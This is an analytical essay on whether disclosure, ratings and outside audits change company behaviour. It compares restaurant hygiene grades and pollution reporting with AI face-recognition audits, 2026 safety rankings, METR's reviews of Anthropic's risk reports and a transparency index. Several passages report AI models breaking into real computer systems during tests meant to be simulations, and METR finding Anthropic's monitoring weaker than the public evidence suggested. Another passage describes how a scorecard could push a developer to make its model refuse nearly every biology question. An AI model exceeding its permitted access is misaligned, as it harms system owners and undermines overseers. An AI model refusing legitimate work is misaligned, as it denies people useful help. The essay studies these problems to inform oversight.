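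Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995. Just before that, one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California. Investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch, and egg producers brought in testing and vaccination. Northern California escaped. Salmonella made up 61% of the food-related admissions in the original data, so to compare Los Angeles with the rest of the state was largely to compare a place recovering from an epidemic with places that had not had one. Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak and did not grade its restaurants:

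| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the first year of the cards, the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis on the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced the cards, and found an "effect" as large as the one in Los Angeles.

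They also found a fault in the statistics. Jin and Leslie had used two kinds of comparison: places without the cards, and digestive illnesses that do not come from food. With both, the effect of the cards should be

$$(\Delta F_{LA} - \Delta F_{C}) - (\Delta D_{LA} - \Delta D_{C}),$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in food-related admissions after the cards arrived, $\Delta D$ is the change in other digestive admissions, and $C$ is the comparison area. The changes are in logarithms, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%. If the comparison area is the rest of Southern California, $\Delta F$ is −0.19 in both places, while $\Delta D$ is 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The effect is roughly zero. But the original model allowed the comparison area only one trend for both sorts of illness. That trend is the average of a fall and a rise, about −0.05, and using it for both turns the same data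 into an apparent effect of −0.28, a fall of about a quarter.

This fault does not explain the whole disagreement. The corrected model still shows a fall of about 18% where display was compulsory, with the rest of California as the comparison area and the original five years of data. The effect disappears when Ho and colleagues compare Los Angeles with its neighbours, or when they add campylobacter, the other main foodborne infection, which gives salmonella less weight.

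In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and Northern California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of the cards might have spread to nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and inspectors needed months to visit the roughly 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. Any benefit should have appeared in Los Angeles first and elsewhere later. Instead, admissions fell by similar amounts across the region, continuing a decline that began after the outbreak peaked in 1994.

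The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, so there is little reason to believe that the cards kept people out of hospital. The evidence that diners reacted still stands, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores.

Research on New York City, which made restaurants post letter grades from 2010, has a similar weakness. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But infections also fell by 7.5% a year in the surrounding counties, compared with 8.8% in the city. Firestone and Hedberg suggest this may be because commuters ate in cleaner city restaurants, but a regional trend could also explain it. The city had also changed how often it inspected restaurants and increased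 the risk of fines.

The evidence on customers is stronger and suggests that presentation matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A prominent alert about poor conditions reduced them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert.

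### Toxic emissions and share prices

Pollution is a closer parallel than restaurant hygiene to the AI risks that fall on people other than the customer. People who live beside a chemical plant usually cannot move as easily as a diner who sees a C grade can eat somewhere else, and most of them buy nothing from the plant.

Since 1987, US law has required manufacturing plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports in the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting requirement does not limit how much plants may release, but reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994.

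The EPA first published the figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about the heavier polluters, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day of publication. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut emissions by more than others in their industry. These results seem to support the market argument that disclosure affects investors, whose reaction leads companies to pollute less.

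Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, disputes the link to investors. A study of this kind estimates how a company's shares would normally have moved on a given day and counts any difference as a reaction to the news. Averaging over many companies makes the result more precise if their shares move independently. But the EPA published every company's figures on the same day. If other news moved all oil shares that day, fifty falling share prices would be closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. In 1990, for example, the oil exporters' group OPEC announced a price increase on the day the figures came out.

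Bui tested this by treating all the oil companies in the inventory as a single portfolio. Returns were unusual at the 5% level on four of the 50 days around the announcements, with two rises and two falls. Chance alone would produce two or three such days. These companies also did not do detectably worse than oil companies that had nothing to report.

Results differ in other industries. Massier and Römer (2012), in *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century*, used a method suited to events that affect every company at once and found that German companies lost value when a compulsory European register published their emissions. But investors cannot be the only reason plants became cleaner. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that when the EPA added chemicals to the US list, plants owned by privately held companies improved faster than others, even though those companies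 have no public share price to protect.

Regulation is a more likely cause, at least at refineries. Bui found that they released fewer toxic chemicals where they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, which the law did limit. They also became much cleaner after their state set a numerical goal for reducing toxic releases. Bui concludes that if disclosure helped, it probably did so by giving state and local governments the information they needed to regulate. Nobody tracked these emissions before 1987, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't settle the matter.

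Cohen (2001), who had worked on the earlier study of share prices, accepts in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* that the inventory led firms to reduce emissions. He warns, however, that other programmes may not repeat its success unless we know how it worked. Several studies suggest that when a company's shares fall after a spill or a prosecution, the loss reflects only the fines and clean-up costs that investors expect, not damage to its reputation. Cohen gives more weight to other pressures. Emissions fell further in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and managers told him that they watched competitors' figures to see where their own company ranked.

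The totals may also overstate the improvement. Doshi and colleagues found that large firms reduced their overall emissions without significantly reducing the most harmful ones. Cohen points out that a company could leave the top of the list by turning a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier. The plants reported the figures themselves, and the EPA checked only small samples.

Publication also risked revealing trade secrets. One company official told Cohen that he had used public records on emissions and permits to reconstruct his own firm's production process to within a few percentage points. Some AI developers similarly say that detailed safety reports would help their rivals.

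### Ratings that companies did not ask for

Outside raters can put pressure on a company without its consent. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied an agency that rated companies' environmental records for socially responsible investors and had recently started covering more companies. The newly covered companies that received poor ratings later cut toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The agency chose which companies to rate, so the ratings were neither voluntary disclosure nor a legal requirement, although the emissions data came from the compulsory inventory.

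This is the closest precedent here for an AI scorecard, and it is encouraging because the outcome measured was pollution rather than the quality of companies' reports. But the response was greatest in heavily regulated industries, where a poor rating might lead to an inspection as well as worry investors. Companies that start with high emissions also have more to cut, and better comparison groups only partly correct for this.

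Hospital report cards show how a rating can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, and hospitals could not opt out. A surgeon can lower a death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. Statistical adjustments for how ill patients were cannot fully correct for this, because they don't capture everything a surgeon sees. David Dranove and colleagues, in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. They found that report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals but also led hospitals to select healthier patients for surgery. The net result was higher spending and worse health, especially among the sickest, at least in the short run.

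Something similar could happen with AI. If a scorecard counts how often a model gives dangerous answers about biology, a developer can improve its grade by making the model refuse nearly every biology question, but students and doctors would then lose a useful tool.

### Programmes that companies chose to join

Of the schemes described so far, only the voluntary versions of restaurant grading let a business withhold its results. Purely voluntary programmes have a worse record.

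The US chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on safety and pollution. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members with other chemical companies. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside verification and no explicit penalties, so a company could join for the sake of its reputation and carry on as before. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

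In 1991 the EPA launched its 33/50 programme, which invited companies to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Total releases fell by more than the target. But the EPA measured the reductions from 1988, so it counted cuts that companies had made before the programme began.

Studies with comparison groups differ on how much the programme reduced releases. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that participating chemical companies cut their releases by more than they otherwise would have. In 2006, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that the law was already phasing out, and found no reduction due to the programme in several major industries, including chemicals. In 2007, Khanna and Martina Vidovic attributed the decline in releases to a trend independent of the programme.

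Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined results from several such programmes in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2008). On average, participants did not improve more than non-participants, and they compared especially badly in programmes that let them monitor themselves. A well-designed programme might do better than these averages, but they give little reason to expect much from an AI pledge that nobody checks.

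Investors do not always reward companies for joining voluntary environmental programmes. According to *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, share prices fell when companies announced that they had joined Climate Leaders, an EPA programme with targets for cutting greenhouse gases. Joining Ceres, which asked for more general environmental commitments, had no significant effect. Investors may have expected the targets to cost money and the general commitments to change little.

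Voluntary disclosure has a somewhat better record with investors than voluntary promises do. Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz (2014), in *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures*, found that large US companies were worth less the more carbon they emitted, but that those which reported their emissions were worth more than comparable companies that did not. This is what we would expect if investors treat a failure to report as bad news. The result depends on a statistical correction for companies choosing whether to report, and it does not show whether those that reported went on to emit less.

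### Conditions for success, and how AI compares

Four conditions help to separate the schemes that changed behaviour from those that did not:

1. Outsiders can measure every firm in the same way.
2. People can observe the outcome that matters, and so check the measure against it.
3. The audience can switch to another firm, or has some other way to make a bad result costly.
4. Firms that join a voluntary scheme face a penalty for breaking its rules.

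**Comparable measures.** Los Angeles restaurants were inspected against a checklist they did not write, but AI developers mostly choose their own tests. Their results may therefore not be comparable, and scorecards rely largely on what the companies publish. Having one outside body run the same tests on every model would be closer to a hygiene inspection, though the grades could still be unreliable. *Fudging the Nudge*, which covers more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that large differences between New York's inspectors undermined the city's grades.

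**Observable outcomes.** Customers soon notice a chatbot that gives false information, but the worst AI risks involve rare events. If one developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 0.1% chance, the first is ten times as dangerous but still has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, against 99% for the second. The public could learn very little from a clean record about which developer was safer. Even with hundreds of hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles every year, researchers could not agree on whether the restaurant grades had reduced them.

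**Customers who can switch.** Restaurants depend on customers who can eat elsewhere and who may come back. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that the number of repeat customers in an area affected how strongly reputation encouraged good hygiene, though posted grades still brought a significant improvement. Ratings also work better when customers want the same thing. Leslie doubted that report cards would work as well for health insurers, because some people want the cheapest plan and others the best care (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). AI customers can often switch to a rival model, so pressure from them may help with faults that hurt them directly. For harm to other people, the better comparison is with toxic emissions, where local campaigners and state governments probably did more than customers.

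Most AI pledges, like the early version of Responsible Care, set no penalty for companies that break them. King and Lenox needed emissions data from members and non-members to show that Responsible Care was not working, and they had it only because the law required both groups to report. Researchers have no comparable record of what AI developers do, so a pledge with the same weakness could look successful for much longer.

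## What happened after outside researchers tested AI products and named the companies

If a company sells access to an AI product, outsiders can test it without the company's records and name the company when they publish the results. Researchers did this in 2017 with software that classifies faces. A year later they tested the same companies again, along with two that they had not named before. Together, the two tests are the closest that research on AI companies has come to a controlled comparison.

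### The first audit and the re-test

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran the first test, known as Gender Shades, in May 2017. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, that judged from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Women made up as few as 22.5% of the faces in the photo collections that developers commonly used to test such software, and people with darker skin as few as 5.4%. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of members of parliament, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% had darker skin. The software was wrong about 1% of the time for the lighter-skinned men in these photographs and up to 35% of the time for the darker-skinned women.

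The researchers largely followed the usual practice in computer security of warning a manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named no companies. The *New York Times* reported the results with the names on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190 days.

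Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each company's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
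| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. At two companies that had not been named, Amazon and Kairos, the rate was 31.37% and 22.50% respectively.

These figures describe the products themselves, so a company could not improve them just by publishing more. When IBM ran its own version of the test on its new software, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers to which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. Customers who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the problem nearly solved.

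### Whether the audit caused the improvement

Amazon and Kairos had probably improved less than the three companies that the researchers named. The main weakness of the study is that nobody had tested these two in 2017, so they might have improved as fast as the others from a worse start. But if Amazon's software had improved by 17.7 points, the smallest improvement among the named companies, its error rate for darker-skinned women would have started at 49%, about as bad as tossing a coin. Kairos would have started at 40%, which is worse than any result in the first audit.

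Other differences between the companies could explain that, because the researchers did not choose them at random. They chose the original three partly for their market share, and later added Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos had therefore felt some of the pressure, so it is a poor example of a company left alone. With three companies in one group and two in the other, one unusual firm could also change the result. The companies' own statements are some evidence that the audit had an effect, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

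The companies may also have prepared for this particular test. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the first paper contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild the collection.

A later audit partly answers both objections. *Saving Face* (2020) tested several companies on a different set of photographs, after the 2018 results had named Amazon too. The gap on the gender task was 0.50 points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, but 19.10 for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered. Microsoft's improvement was therefore not limited to the first set of photographs, and Amazon had nearly closed its gap after being named. The exact size of Amazon's improvement is uncertain because the photographs differed, but as before, the companies already named had much smaller gaps than the one that had not been.

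In the same audit, Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them. Both did less well on other tasks, which suggests that companies fix the problems auditors publicise and leave other problems alone.

Raji and Buolamwini added more evidence of this kind when they revisited the study in 2023. By then NIST, the agency behind the AI Risk Management Framework, had tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The audit may have influenced NIST as well as the companies it named. NIST had not measured such differences in its regular tests before Gender Shades, according to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues,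 2022), a study of auditing in AI and other fields.

The revisit also describes a harm caused by fixing the problem. IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, and the people in them had no chance to consent. A company can also use a good result on one test to distract from other faults. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that used a civil liberties group's method to claim perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, but did not address the legal challenges over how it had obtained its photographs.

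By 2023 IBM had left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft had stopped selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. The three companies announced these decisions in June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial equity, so the decisions can't be credited to the audit alone.

Gender Shades is good evidence that naming companies can change a product, but the conditions were favourable. The fault was easy to measure, and the companies appear to have fixed it largely with more varied training data. Correcting it also reduced overall error by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the named companies. Buyers wanted that accuracy, even though they were often not the people the software misjudged. Companies would have a commercial reason to resist a safety measure that delayed a product or made it less useful.

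### Rankings of today's models

Two organisations began ranking the safety of current AI models in 2026. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, launched a public leaderboard in July. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reported a hundredfold gap between the safeguards on different leading models. A gap that large would give security-conscious buyers a reason to choose one model over another, and the lowest-ranked developers an example to copy.

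The other ranking is the Safety Index, which covers 56 models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it in *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects. These subjects include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm and danger to children.

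The index also counts harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything cannot rank first. But refusals carry more weight, so a developer unsure about a borderline question gains more by having the model refuse it.

The index tests commercial models through the developer's own service, with any safety filters running. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate filters, because a malicious user could leave them out. A commercial developer can therefore raise its score by adding a filter, while an open-weight developer has to change the model itself.

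Like the face-classification audits, these rankings cover only part of what could go wrong. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and privacy for now, because the right response is often a matter of judgement. Its index measures refusals, but a model that refuses every dangerous request could still do damage during a legitimate task. Artificial Analysis notes that models have recently caused harm while pursuing goals their users gave them. The companies also helped choose the subjects. More than 20 organisations worked with Artificial Analysis on the accompanying list of risks, and industry partners identified which harms concerned them most. Its main partners, NVIDIA and Microsoft, both build models themselves.

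The index is only a few days old, so it is too early to tell whether developers respond to it. FAR.AI's leaderboard has been public for longer, but developers release new models every few months and have many reasons to improve them. A better score after July would therefore not show that the ranking caused the improvement. The index also covers 56 models, which leaves few serious competitors outside it to serve as a comparison group.

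The order in which Artificial Analysis adds subjects to its index could provide a substitute. It plans to cover privacy, deception and bias in a later version, so somebody could test the same models on those subjects now, without publishing the results, and again in a year. If the models improved much more on the harms already in the index, this would suggest that the index had influenced developers, and that they had focused mainly on what it measured, as *Saving Face* found with Amazon and Microsoft.

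### Checking a company's own account of its risks

Product tests cannot reveal some of the most important risks. A customer cannot test a model that a developer uses only in-house, or find out how closely the developer's staff monitor it. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own account, as do most scorecards of company policies.

Anthropic began letting METR check its account of its models' risks in 2025. That October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report and described the exercise as practice for obligations it might later take on under its own safety framework.

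By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" in its latest Risk Report. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In July, it had disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations.

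In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

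This result is much less reassuring than "METR agrees that the risk is low". If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, that reassurance no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. The point about monitoring would also have been hard for an outsider to make, because it depended on material that was not public.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing from the company.

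### What Anthropic changed

The clearest record of Anthropic responding to METR comes from an earlier round. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent the company a draft of its first review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two objections it had rated significant and six it had rated minor.

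Most of this was better disclosure. Anthropic revised its arguments and evidence, which helps readers but doesn't make any model safer. METR had also recommended a change in practice, advising Anthropic to monitor closer to 100% of the in-house use of its coding tool, up from about 10%. Seven months later, Jurkovic and colleagues still had doubts about the company's monitoring.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how access to unpublished details can help reviewers correct a public claim. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and reported that none of them thought so. Five had first given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had followed up with each of them. METR learned that one of the five had never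 directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The survey was weak evidence even after that correction, because its most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was zero would have given the same answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

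One change went beyond the wording of a report, and it began before METR had seen the records involved. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three incidents. In August, while assembling records for METR's outside review, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

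The fourth incident also shows how little a reviewer can conclude from a clean record. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into somebody's system during a test. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident about the model without weeks of public use free of major incidents. That was a fair statement about public use, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the break-in at the time.

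The effect of the October review is harder to determine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already set out the company's response to the incidents on 31 August, seven weeks before METR published the review. Anthropic also made its biggest concession to outside reviewers before the review came out, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access like that of an employee. Chief executive Dario Amodei had promised this in September, and Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The incidents, the accord and a year of work with METR could all have contributed.

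### Reviewers who need permission

The new terms largely addressed one of METR's long-standing complaints. In March, METR had said it wanted companies to lose the power to veto its reviews and keep only the power to remove sensitive details. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and can publish their conclusions without a veto. The company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

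Anthropic maintained in its August report that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research enough to cross its threshold for concern. In November, with access to much more internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

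Readers could not check most of the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared the same day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is the disclosure cost that Ding modelled, and a reasonable concern. METR could at least tell readers that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. But nothing was redacted from the lightweight October review, while the much deeper November review lost most of its best evidence. The public therefore has to rely more on reviewers' word when a company shows them more in confidence.

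This makes the reviewers' independence important, and SE Gyges (2026) disputes it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, whereas an accountant with close personal ties to an audit client would have to step aside. METR also acknowledges that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees.

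METR's published criticism is some evidence against the charge, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call its host's report "far from adequate". But in every review described here, METR ended up agreeing with Anthropic about the overall level of risk. Anthropic may have been right each time, but a friendly reviewer would have produced the same record, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence have no good way to tell the difference.

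Auditors in other industries do not have to rely on a company's goodwill for access. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to get confidential information, such as entering a plant or examining its records. They also found that audits can go wrong when the company chooses and pays its auditor, or can use a non-disclosure agreement to keep the findings secret.

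Voluntary access also affects which companies the public hears about. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A developer that expects a bad review can decline, and then no reviewer will publish a finding that its monitoring is weak. Unless customers and journalists treat that refusal as bad news, a company may get more criticism for allowing a review than for declining one.

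## Whether AI companies improve when they are scored repeatedly

Outside reviewers need a company's consent to see its internal records, but anyone can grade what it has made public, so a scorecard can include companies that refuse to cooperate. Grading the same companies again later shows whether their scores have changed. Two scorecards of AI developers have run long enough to allow this comparison. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose first edition came out in October 2023 and third in December 2025, measures only what companies disclose. The AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition came out in July 2026, also tries to judge how they behave.

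### What the transparency index measures

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT grade each developer's most important foundation model (a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots) on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. Some indicators cover what went into the model, including data, human labour and computing power. Others cover its abilities, risks and safeguards, or what happens after release, such as who uses it and how the company enforces its rules.

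Developers earn points for disclosure alone. One of the original indicators was whether a developer reported the wages of the people who prepare its training data, so a developer that paid them badly could still earn the point by reporting what it paid.

Two researchers independently score every indicator, then discuss any disagreements. They send the scores to the company, which can object or supply more information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that this exchange raised the average score by almost 10 points that year, so a company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into replying.

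The average went up and then down, but the method changed each time:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Who gathered the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

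### Why scores rose in 2024

The average score rose 21 points in the seven months after a poor first result, but most of the rise came from a change in how the researchers collected information. In 2023 they searched public documents. In 2024 they asked each company for a report covering every indicator, and then published the reports. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the average company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score, or two-thirds of the rise. The rest could reflect earlier improvements, a different set of companies, or documents that the researchers had missed the first time.

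Bommasani and colleagues also compared companies they had scored before with companies they were scoring for the first time, as Raji and Buolamwini had done when they re-tested face-classification software. In 2024, the eight previously scored companies were ahead of the other six by about 1 point. If bad publicity in 2023 had driven the improvement, the gap should have been much larger, as it was in the face-classification tests.

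The six newcomers are an imperfect comparison group because they had all agreed to take part and could read the first edition. Still, the most likely explanation is that a direct request for information, followed by publication, worked about as well on newcomers as on companies that had already scored poorly.

Much of the information companies gave the researchers was about things they had already done. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 points to 75 with the same model, Jurassic-2. It reported for the first time that building the model had emitted 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The total score on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they used no outside workers. Without those three, it was 36%. OpenAI, also scored on the same model both times, gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool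 for detecting machine-written text.

Bommasani and colleagues think the index probably contributed to the rise but warn that companies rarely explain why they change. They point to a 2022 study of a similar ranking that graded technology companies on privacy and free expression. The researcher read the ranking organisation's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. Similar interviews at AI companies would be better evidence of whether the index influences them than another year of scores.

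### How much of the 2025 fall was real

The average then fell by 17 points, mostly because the set of companies changed. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only 6 points on average, from 55 to 49. The five that dropped out had averaged about 63, while the four that replaced them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

The 6-point figure averages two gains and seven declines. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. The other seven fell from an average of 54 to 39. Mistral dropped from 55 to 18 and Meta from 60 to 31.

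Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

The average score for these six companies rose by 7 points over the two years, but AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started lowest, account for the whole increase. The average for the other four fell from 44.5 to 38. Meta and OpenAI went from being the two most transparent of the six in 2023 to the two least transparent.

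Stricter indicators explain some of the decline since 2024. A company could once score a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get. For example, a company now has to name only its five largest sources of each type of data, and it can sometimes score a point for information it lacks by naming the supplier that has it. Rescoring the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators would show the net effect. Wan and colleagues instead looked for cases where a company had stopped disclosing something.

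Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then stopped giving a figure. Meta stopped reporting how many chips it used and gave only their type and the total hours they ran. It also published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Changes in how companies were scored can't explain these omissions.

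Mistral's fall is harder to interpret. The researchers scored a model that anyone could download in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Mistral also didn't write its own report in 2025, so the researchers wrote it. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, while those that left the work to the researchers scored 25. The companies that didn't write their own do seem to be less open in general, because they also scored lower on six indicators that anyone can check from outside, such as whether the developer has released its code. But their low scores also partly reflect what the researchers could not find. Anthropic left its report to the researchers too and lost only 5 points, though it corresponded with them at length afterwards.

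The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. This is a serious weakness of repeated scoring, since most of the 2024 improvement came from companies answering a request. Companies that stop answering lose some points, but many evidently accept that loss.

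### What companies still keep to themselves

Companies mostly disclose least where economic models predict that disclosure would cost them most. In 2025 the average developer scored 27% for disclosure about the data, computing power and other resources that went into its model, 46% for the model itself and 49% for its use. Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes to its model, which cost little and help customers. Google told the researchers that figures for computing power could reveal its methods to competitors. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect its intellectual property and competitive advantages.

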